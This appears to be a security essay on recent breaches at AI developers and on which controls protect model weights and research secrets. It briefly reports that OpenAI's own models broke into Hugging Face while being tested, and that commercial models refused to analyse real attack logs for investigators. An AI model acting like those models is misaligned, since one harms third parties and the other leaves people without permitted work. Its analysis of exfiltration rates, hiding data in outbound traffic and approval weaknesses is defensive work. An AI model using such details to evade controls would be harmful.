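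A poisoned package is shared code to which an attacker has added malware. Programmers routinely install shared code, and one package often brings in many others, so a victim can install a poisoned one without doing anything unusual. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP poisoned TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TanStack is downloaded more than 177 million times a week.

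The malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could access and copied a limited number of credentials but no other information. OpenAI isolated the affected computers and accounts, ended login sessions, replaced every credential in the repositories and temporarily restricted new code releases. It found no sign that anyone had used what the malware collected. If that is right, OpenAI interrupted an identity-based attack after the attackers stole the credentials but before they logged in with them.

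The repositories also contained certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Computers use the signature to check that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief could have used the certificates to pass off malware as ChatGPT. In 2022, criminals signed malware with certificates stolen from Nvidia. OpenAI replaced its certificates and gave Mac users until June 12 to update their apps.

After an earlier attack through a different package, OpenAI began setting employees' computers to refuse packages that were too new. These settings would have stopped the later attack, but the two infected computers did not have them yet.

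The same attack shows why even a short delay before installing new packages helps. It infected a developer's computer at Mistral, a French AI company, and spread by publishing poisoned versions of Mistral's own packages. According to Mistral (2026), these were online for only about three hours. One set didn't work because it called for a file that didn't exist. The other searched for credentials on any Linux machine where a program loaded it. A customer who waited a day would have avoided both, as long as somebody else was checking the packages in the meantime.

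Mistral and the hackers, TeamPCP, disagree about what Mistral lost. Mistral said in its security advisory that it had found no impact on its infrastructure. TeamPCP offered to sell 450 Mistral code repositories, about five gigabytes in all, for no more than $25,000. TechRadar reports the theft of 450 repositories as a fact, but the number comes from the sellers. Mistral confirmed that the hackers had compromised a code management system but denied that they had reached its core code or research environments. The low price suggests that the files were worth less than the hackers claimed, though stolen code may also be hard to sell.

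### Hugging Face: an exploit, then credentials

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented of the twelve, because both the victim and the company responsible for the intruder have described it. Hugging Face's servers automatically process uploaded datasets, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset used two flaws in this process to run its own code on one of the servers. The intruder then took control of the machine, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems and, over a weekend, moved into several internal groups of servers.

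This attack would appear as an exploit in a chart of entry routes. But the intruder apparently spread by using real credentials, so a defender watching only for exploits would have missed most of the attack. The intruder also used software to control the machines remotely, so the attack was not malware-free.

Hugging Face reported that an AI system had run the whole attack, but did not know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had broken in while it was testing their hacking abilities (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The case shows that the route works, but is not evidence that criminals prefer it.

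Hugging Face detected the attack with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The system flagged the break-in after connecting several alerts, none of which was enough to reveal it alone. Investigators then had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. They first tried commercial models, but those refused to process real attack commands, so they ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own servers.

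To remove the intruder, Hugging Face fixed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests staff responded more slowly on the weekend of the attack. The company found the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but had not tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download.

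Researchers at the security company Hacktron, who got into OpenAI that same month, also used software flaws to gain logins. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes them as saying they combined two critical flaws to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, reports that one flaw was in a forum and the other in OpenAI's single sign-on. With help from Anthropic's model, the researchers reached internal systems in under 72 hours. Single sign-on seems to have let them use the forum to get into much more important accounts.

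### Vendors that hold a developer's secrets

An AI developer can lose secrets when attackers breach a supplier rather than the developer itself. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data, works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026, TeamPCP added malware that collected credentials to LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

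Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Nolan reports that nobody has explained how the group got the data. The obvious explanation is that Lapsus$ logged in with credentials stolen by the malware, since security researchers believe that Lapsus$ and TeamPCP had begun to cooperate. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. The stolen data may have revealed how the developers train their models, though no developer has confirmed that.

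Mercor's breach seems to have contributed to another one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to about 40 companies, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Members of a private chat group were using it the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how they did it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. The group then guessed where the model was online, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor.

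Of the cases involving outsiders, this case best fits the slogan that attackers log in, because it involved no malware and, as far as anyone has reported, no exploit. The evidence is fairly good, since the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, and said it had no evidence of access beyond the vendor's environment.

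The group could use the model, but nobody has reported that it copied the weights. Anthropic can cut off someone using a model on its servers, although the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Someone with the weights could run the model on other computers indefinitely, without Anthropic's monitoring. David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, told Fortune that if a chat group had got in, China already had. That may be true, but while the chat group's success shows that getting access was easy, it doesn't show who else had done it.

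The Mixpanel breach of November 2025 was less serious for OpenAI, whose own systems were unaffected. Mixpanel analyzed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. Attackers sent Mixpanel's employees fraudulent text messages, got into its systems and exported a dataset. eWEEK's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* lists names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details among the data. As in the Drift thefts, a supplier's data could help with a later attack, since phishers could use it to identify people likely to have OpenAI accounts.

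### Employees who misuse their access

In 2024 the US Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets about AI. It alleged that he took more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two companies based in China. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Each step used a legitimate program and the access that came with his job.

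The other insider case barely involved computers. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI's staff found it about two days later, plugged into a USB port. Its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations, not with stealing trade secrets.

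Alfozan also allegedly used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). With such a tool, an employee, or an outsider who steals an employee's login, no longer has to know where to look or whom to ask.

How much an insider or someone with a stolen login can reach depends on how a company divides up its information. Five people familiar with OpenAI told reporters that it kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could read details of unrelated projects. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the main one does not contain model weights. AsiaOne also reports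 that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

### North Korean IT workers

North Korean IT workers, who made up most of Mandiant's insider cases in 2025, get valid credentials by being hired. The worker applies for a remote job under a stolen or invented identity. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it running, often beside dozens of others in a "laptop farm". The worker controls the laptop from abroad with remote management software or a small device plugged into it, so the connection appears to come from an American home. Most of the salary goes to the North Korean government.

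MFA doesn't prevent this, because the company enrolled the worker itself. EDR may detect the remote-control software, but a plug-in device can imitate an ordinary keyboard and screen. The company has the best chance of catching the worker before the first login, by checking that the same person attended the interview, appears on the identity documents and collects the laptop.

Many of these workers do the job and want only the pay, but some also steal data. The FBI has warned that some have extorted employers after losing their jobs. In June 2025 American prosecutors described a scheme that had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies. Someone involved in the scheme had opened restricted technical files at a Californian defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. This case is the closest parallel to those in the table, although the contractor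 did not develop frontier models.

### What twelve cases can support

Figures for the whole technology sector suggest that AI developers should expect to be targets, though they are a small part of that sector. High technology was the largest group in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, at 17%, and CrowdStrike saw more hands-on attacks against technology than against any other sector. Technology could rank first because it has many companies, or because they are more likely to be customers of Mandiant and CrowdStrike. The rankings don't show how intruders get in.

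We can't estimate that missing figure from the twelve cases. Seven of them involve an outsider and a published entry route, if we count the Mythos group as outsiders, and none of the seven is known to have begun with a stolen password. But even if stolen credentials started 13% of breaches at AI companies, as they do in Verizon's data, a random set of seven breaches would include no such case about 38% of the time. These seven also aren't a random set, since three of them came from TeamPCP's poisoned packages.

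Uneven disclosure also distorts the public record. Extortionists advertise their thefts, and many laws require companies to report stolen personal data, but a private company that loses only research secrets may not have to tell anyone. One reason OpenAI gave for keeping the 2023 break-in quiet was that no customer data was stolen. Breaches by spies seeking an AI developer's research are therefore the kind least likely to become public.

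This limits what we can conclude about model weights. TeamPCP offered five gigabytes of data from Mistral, which is far too little to contain a frontier model. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, or 200 times as much. Lapsus$ claimed several terabytes of data from Mercor, but a supplier of training data has little reason to hold its customers' weights.

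Model weights have leaked without a break-in. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a version of one of Mistral's older models. Those leaks became known because the people responsible published the files. A government that stole a frontier model would have strong reason not to publish it, and the developer might not notice the theft, since the BRICKSTORM intrusions went undetected for a long time.

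## What should a firm that relies on technical controls change?

A firm that relies on technical controls should keep its software defenses and add stronger controls on accounts, many of which are also technical. It should also set procedures for decisions that software can't make well, such as whether a caller who says she has lost her phone is really an employee. Experiments give it little reason to spend more on ordinary phishing training. Its most valuable files need further controls that work however an intruder got in.

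### The argument for moving money

The slogan that attackers log in suggests an argument about spending. Applied to AI developers, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers take the cheapest route to what they want.
2. Logging in gets them past many technical controls.
3. AI developers spend most of their security money on technical controls.
4. AI developers should therefore move money from technical controls to people and procedures.

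Attackers generally take the easiest route, as the weakest-link model assumes, but this doesn't establish that logging in is the easiest. In the latest Verizon and Mandiant figures, more than twice as many intrusions start with an exploit as with stolen credentials.

A company whose technical controls miss stolen logins may just need different ones. Logging in gets intruders past some controls. EDR on a laptop can't detect a theft from Salesforce's servers, and a fake login page can relay a one-time code. But Okta's address restriction, which is also a technical control, stopped an intruder who had a valid token.

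Even if all three premises were true, moving money from patching to the help desk could make a company easier to break into. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder needs 5 units of effort to exploit the company's software and 3 to deceive its help desk. If the company spends new money on the help desk and raises the 3 to 6, the easiest way in takes 5 units instead of 3. If it takes the money from patching instead, and exploiting the software then takes only 2 units, the easiest way in drops from 3 to 2.

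In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, Anthropic (2026) instead concludes from the weakest-link idea that it has to get many small things right. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

### What AI developers have published

The claim about how AI developers spend their money is the hardest to check. Anthropic has published a fairly detailed list of controls, which it introduced in May 2025 as part of a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) highlights four of more than 100 new security measures:

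- Limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights.
- Approval by a second person before any employee gets access to the weights.
- Company devices that run only approved programs.
- Extra reviews and digital signatures for changes to important code.

Other changes include hardware keys for logging in, sessions that expire, narrow permissions and decoys that alert the firm when an intruder touches them. In an earlier plan, Anthropic (2026) proposed using fake model weights as decoys.

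Most of these measures are technical, which gives some support to the claim about spending, but a list of controls doesn't show what each one costs. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need. This figure measures staffing rather than spending, and Anthropic did not divide it between technical and other work.

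OpenAI has described some similar measures, including restricted repositories for sensitive work and a delay before employees' computers accept new software packages. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026. This suggests a large increase in spending but doesn't show what the engineers are working on. Neither company's figures can show whether it spends too little on people and procedures.

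A published budget might not settle the question either. It could list hardware keys under technology, even though they protect employees' logins, and the engineers who maintain EDR under staff. Some security costs wouldn't appear in a security budget. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. That delay could cost a company that sells access to its latest models more than a large order of hardware keys would.

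### Technical controls that protect logins

"Technical" and "human" are poor categories for security spending, because most identity attacks involve both. The intruder deceives a person to get something a computer will accept. A company can work on either step, and it helps to ask which one each control blocks.

| Control | What it blocks | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key | Stealing a login through a fake page or a phone call | Stealing a session after login; persuading the help desk to register a new key |
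| Sessions tied to one device | Using a copied session token on another machine | Working through the employee's own machine |
| Short-lived tokens | Returning days later with the same token | Copying data before the token expires; renewing the token |
| Narrow permissions | Reaching data that the account doesn't need | Stealing the data that it does need |
| Identity checks before account recovery | Posing as an employee who has lost her phone | Bribing the person who makes the check; using a convincing false identity |

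The first four are technical controls, and the last is a procedure.

A hardware key resists phishing because each secret it stores works only for one website's address. The key stores the secret when an employee registers it with the site. At each login, the site sends a new challenge, which the key signs with the secret. A fake page has a different address, so the key won't produce a signature that the real site would accept. The employee also can't read the secret to a caller, because she never sees it.

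A company loses much of this protection if it keeps weaker login methods as a backup. An intruder who can click "try another way" and enter a code from a text message will probably do that. Account recovery creates the same problem if a help desk will register a new key for anyone who knows an employee's date of birth, because an intruder then needs only that date to get into the account.

A better recovery procedure uses something the caller doesn't control. The help desk can hang up and call the number already on file, or ask the employee's manager to confirm the request in person. Software can enforce the rule by refusing to register a new device until a second employee approves. These checks are slower, and people who really have lost their phones will complain. A company therefore needs to decide beforehand that it won't punish help-desk staff for making an executive wait.

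The thefts from the law firm, UNC6040's victims and Drift's customers show why a company needs more than one of these controls. At the law firm, the employee let the intruder control her own computer, so tying her session to that computer would not have stopped the intruder. Blocking remote-help programs that the firm didn't use would have been more useful. UNC6040's victims were on Salesforce's real website, where a hardware key would have worked normally and not stopped the theft, so they needed a limit on who could connect applications.

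Employee training would not have prevented the misuse of the Drift tokens. If the tokens had expired after an hour and couldn't be renewed, the intruder at Cloudflare might have had to steal a new one during the four and a half days before the main export. A one-hour limit would not have interrupted the export, which took less than four minutes.

### What staff training achieves

Many companies send their employees fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed an eight-month randomized trial of this method, run in 2023 with 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a medical center in California.

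The medical center randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950 and sent each employee one fake email a month, using ten different emails over the trial. One group received no training, and anyone in it who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, with content that was either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

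On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The simple average across the ten emails was about 14% without training and 12% with it. The difference is real, but an intruder may need only one click. If ten employees receive an email and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 77% without training and 72% with it.

The content of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. If a company's test emails become easier to spot as phishing each month, its click rate could fall and the company could wrongly credit the training.

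The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed the interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The medical center also required a longer security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken it and whether they clicked.

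An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), had a worse result. It followed about 14,000 employees of another organization for 15 months and showed training pages to half of them. In the trained half, 801 employees clicked on at least two phishing emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. Together, the two trials are consistent with training having a small benefit or doing a small harm.

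Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found some benefit from phishing training but concluded that it came from the reminder that phishing exists, not from the lessons. In their view, phishing exploits lapses of attention more than a lack of knowledge. If so, a company could replace the training with a short reminder and save its employees time.

All of this research concerns email, so it doesn't show whether training helps help-desk workers deal with callers. Training seems more promising there, because a help-desk worker has one rule to follow in a recognizable situation, while an employee reading email has to notice one fake message among hundreds of real ones.

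These results are hard to compare directly with evidence for phishing-resistant login, because the trials count clicks, which a hardware key doesn't prevent. Microsoft's 99.9% figure for MFA doesn't help, because it measures the risk of compromise and also covers weaker forms of MFA.

The better reason to prefer hardware keys is that they protect logins even when employees click a link to a fake login page. If 1,000 employees received such a link by email, about 140 would click without training and 120 with it, at the trial's average rates. If they all use hardware keys and the company has turned off weaker methods, the fake page can't collect a usable login from any of them. The keys wouldn't help if the link installed malware instead.

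### Controls that work however the intruder got in

A company can't close every route into its network, so its most valuable files also need protection from an intruder who is already inside. For an AI developer, these files include model weights.

Anthropic requires an employee who needs access to model weights to log in with a physical key, explain the need, and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. An intruder who has taken over one account can request access but can't approve the request.

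Two-person approval has two weaknesses. The second person may approve an intruder's request because it comes from a colleague's real account and gives a plausible reason, so approvers need to check with the colleague through another channel. Also, the servers that run a model have to load its weights, and nobody can approve each read by hand. An intruder who exploits a flaw in one of those servers may get the weights without making a request, so two-person approval is much stronger against stolen logins than against exploits.

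Isolation means keeping the weights on machines with few or no connections to other networks. An air-gapped network has none, which suits storage but not a service that must answer customers over the internet. Such a service needs at least a narrow channel for questions and answers.

Anthropic has changed its mind about how practical isolated networks are. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company doubted they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much the isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not include matching physical security.

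Isolation and two-person approval don't help much if the company has given the same access to a supplier with weaker controls. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent protections, including MFA and approval by several people. The unauthorized use of Mythos through a contractor's account shows that requiring protections from partners doesn't guarantee that access will be secure, although nobody has reported that the weights were at risk.

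### How long it takes to copy a model

Model weights are very large files, which helps defenders. If a company limits how fast data can leave, a thief needs a long time to copy them, and the company has longer to notice.

Copying a terabyte (8 trillion bits) at 10 megabits a second takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. The table uses the same speed for smaller files.

| What the intruder copies | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second |
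|---|---|---|
| A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days |
| The same model, compressed to half a byte per parameter | 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days |
| A model with 50 billion parameters, at half a byte each | 25 gigabytes | 5.6 hours |
| As much data as TeamPCP offered from Mistral | 5 gigabytes | 67 minutes |
| A research document | 10 megabytes | 8 seconds |

Compression usually makes a model somewhat worse, but a thief may accept that to finish four times as fast. A limit of 10 megabits a second gives source code and research documents almost no protection.

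The limit also has to apply to all outgoing data together. If it applies to each connection separately, an intruder with ten connections can copy the terabyte in about 22 hours. Even a combined limit doesn't stop someone from carrying data out of the building on a storage device.

Slowing the thief down helps only if someone notices in time. If an alarm goes off after one day and staff cut the connection at once, the intruder has 108 gigabytes, which is 11% of the full-size file (too little to run the model) or 43% of the compressed one. If nobody reacts over a long weekend, the intruder has the whole compressed file.

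In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, and 122 days in espionage cases. At a limit of 10 megabits a second, an intruder could copy 1.5 terabytes in 14 days and 13 terabytes in 122. The company would have to lower the limit to about 0.76 megabits a second to make copying one terabyte take longer than 122 days.

That comparison is somewhat harsh, because intruders spend part of those days looking for the data, and most of Mandiant's clients probably don't have an alarm on one particular group of servers. But it shows that a bandwidth limit needs its own alarm and someone available to respond at any hour, since a company that takes as long to discover spies as Mandiant's typical client will be far too late.

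The limit on outbound traffic can't always be very low, because customers need their answers. A service that sends out a million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each, uses 32 megabits a second. An intruder who hid stolen weights in 1% of this traffic would take about 290 days to copy a terabyte. The control therefore works quite well for a large model, as long as the company can detect hidden data that takes up more than 1% of the traffic.

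Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. Its stated purpose is to detect tampering, but such a check could also make it harder to hide stolen data in the answers.

In 2025, Anthropic described its bandwidth limits as preliminary. *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company expects them to become low enough that stealing model weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an intruder who had compromised much else. The paper doesn't give the limit, which is sensible, since an intruder could use the number to stay just below it.

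### The case for keeping software defenses

A company that patched more slowly to pay for account controls would weaken itself where intruders most often get in. This is a particularly bad time to do that, because AI models can find flaws quickly.

State attackers' use of edge devices is another reason to keep software defenses strong. Mandiant describes spies using a device's traffic-recording feature to read passwords crossing the network. The spies may never need to access a laptop or server.

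A company that doesn't patch its VPN gateway also puts its employees' logins at risk, because attackers who compromise the gateway can capture passwords as employees enter them. Training wouldn't prevent this, since the employees are using the correct login page. Hardware keys would help because they don't send a reusable secret over the network, but the attackers might still capture session tokens. Patching the gateway protects both the software and the accounts behind it.

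Some existing controls may not be worth what they cost. Retiring an old VPN gateway, for example, saves money and removes a route for attackers. A company that keeps all its data in cloud services and has few servers of its own may reasonably spend less on defending servers and more on defending accounts, because exploits are rare in the cloud. It should base that decision on an inventory of its systems.

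### Preparing for extortion crews

Extortion crews want money and can usually find another victim, so a company can deter them by making an attack more work than the likely payout justifies, even if it can't stop every possible attack. Hardware keys, strict account recovery, limits on connected applications and prompt patching of anything exposed to the internet all make attacks harder. Keeping less data also helps, since a crew can't threaten to publish old customer records that the company has deleted.

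The company also needs to be able to recover. Mandiant reports that ransomware crews in 2025 systematically attacked backups, login systems and the software that controls virtual servers, so that victims would have to pay or rebuild. Some crews deleted backups from cloud storage. Others used badly configured certificate services, which issue a network's digital identity documents, to create administrator accounts that survived password changes.

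Mandiant advises keeping backups outside the company's main login system, in storage that nobody can alter for a set period. Intruders who gain administrator access through a stolen password or an exploit then can't delete them. Backups don't help when a crew only steals data and threatens to publish it, so the company also needs narrow permissions and alarms on bulk exports.

Speed matters more against these intruders than against most spies. Mandiant recommends that companies treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, because the first intruder may have already prepared the machine for a ransomware crew. A company that can't staff its security team at night could let software automatically suspend any account that begins an unusual bulk export, though this will sometimes interrupt a legitimate backup.

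### Preparing for state attackers

A government that wants one developer's research won't give up just because another company is easier to break into. It can spend years on the attempt, use several routes at once and recruit the developer's employees. The developer may not be able to make the attack too difficult to be worthwhile, so it has to aim to detect the intruder and limit what they can take.

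Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for model weights in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organization. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in it.

| Level | Attacker |
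|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' cyber agencies, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations |

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are mainly for attackers around SL3. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and some employees, but not states that specifically target Anthropic. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company probably fails to meet even its own standard.

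Excluding these insiders matters for stolen logins because an outsider who takes over one of their accounts gets the same access. Two-person approval partly covers this gap, but it works less well if the insider really is dishonest and has a good reason to ask for approval.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends more for the industry than the company promises to do alone. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security roughly at SL4 and controls that even the chief executive couldn't bypass. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone because the least careful developers would set the pace if it stopped while others continued. This argument about competition is serious, but it doesn't reduce the risk that the weights will be stolen.

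A developer that wants to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) has to start years in advance, because SL5 affects how it constructs buildings and buys hardware. A company can add hardware keys to its login system in months, but it can't quickly redesign a finished data center. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in the United States. This seems reasonable, since a private company can't easily investigate foreign spies or vet its employees as an intelligence agency would.

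Keeping better logs is a cheaper first step. Many companies delete logs after 90 days, but the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for more than a year on average. Mandiant recommends keeping logs for longer and copying those from network devices to central storage, because the devices hold little data and an intruder who controls one may be able to erase its logs. Old logs can show what intruders took and whether they are still there, though they won't prevent a theft.

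The advice to spend more on people and procedures is strongest for research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, and identifies 44 methods of attack. These secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and a spy can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, which bandwidth limits can't stop. A developer can reduce the damage by telling fewer people about each project, checking who attends meetings and making it easy for employees to report approaches from strangers. These measures make collaboration harder, so a developer has to decide which secrets justify them.
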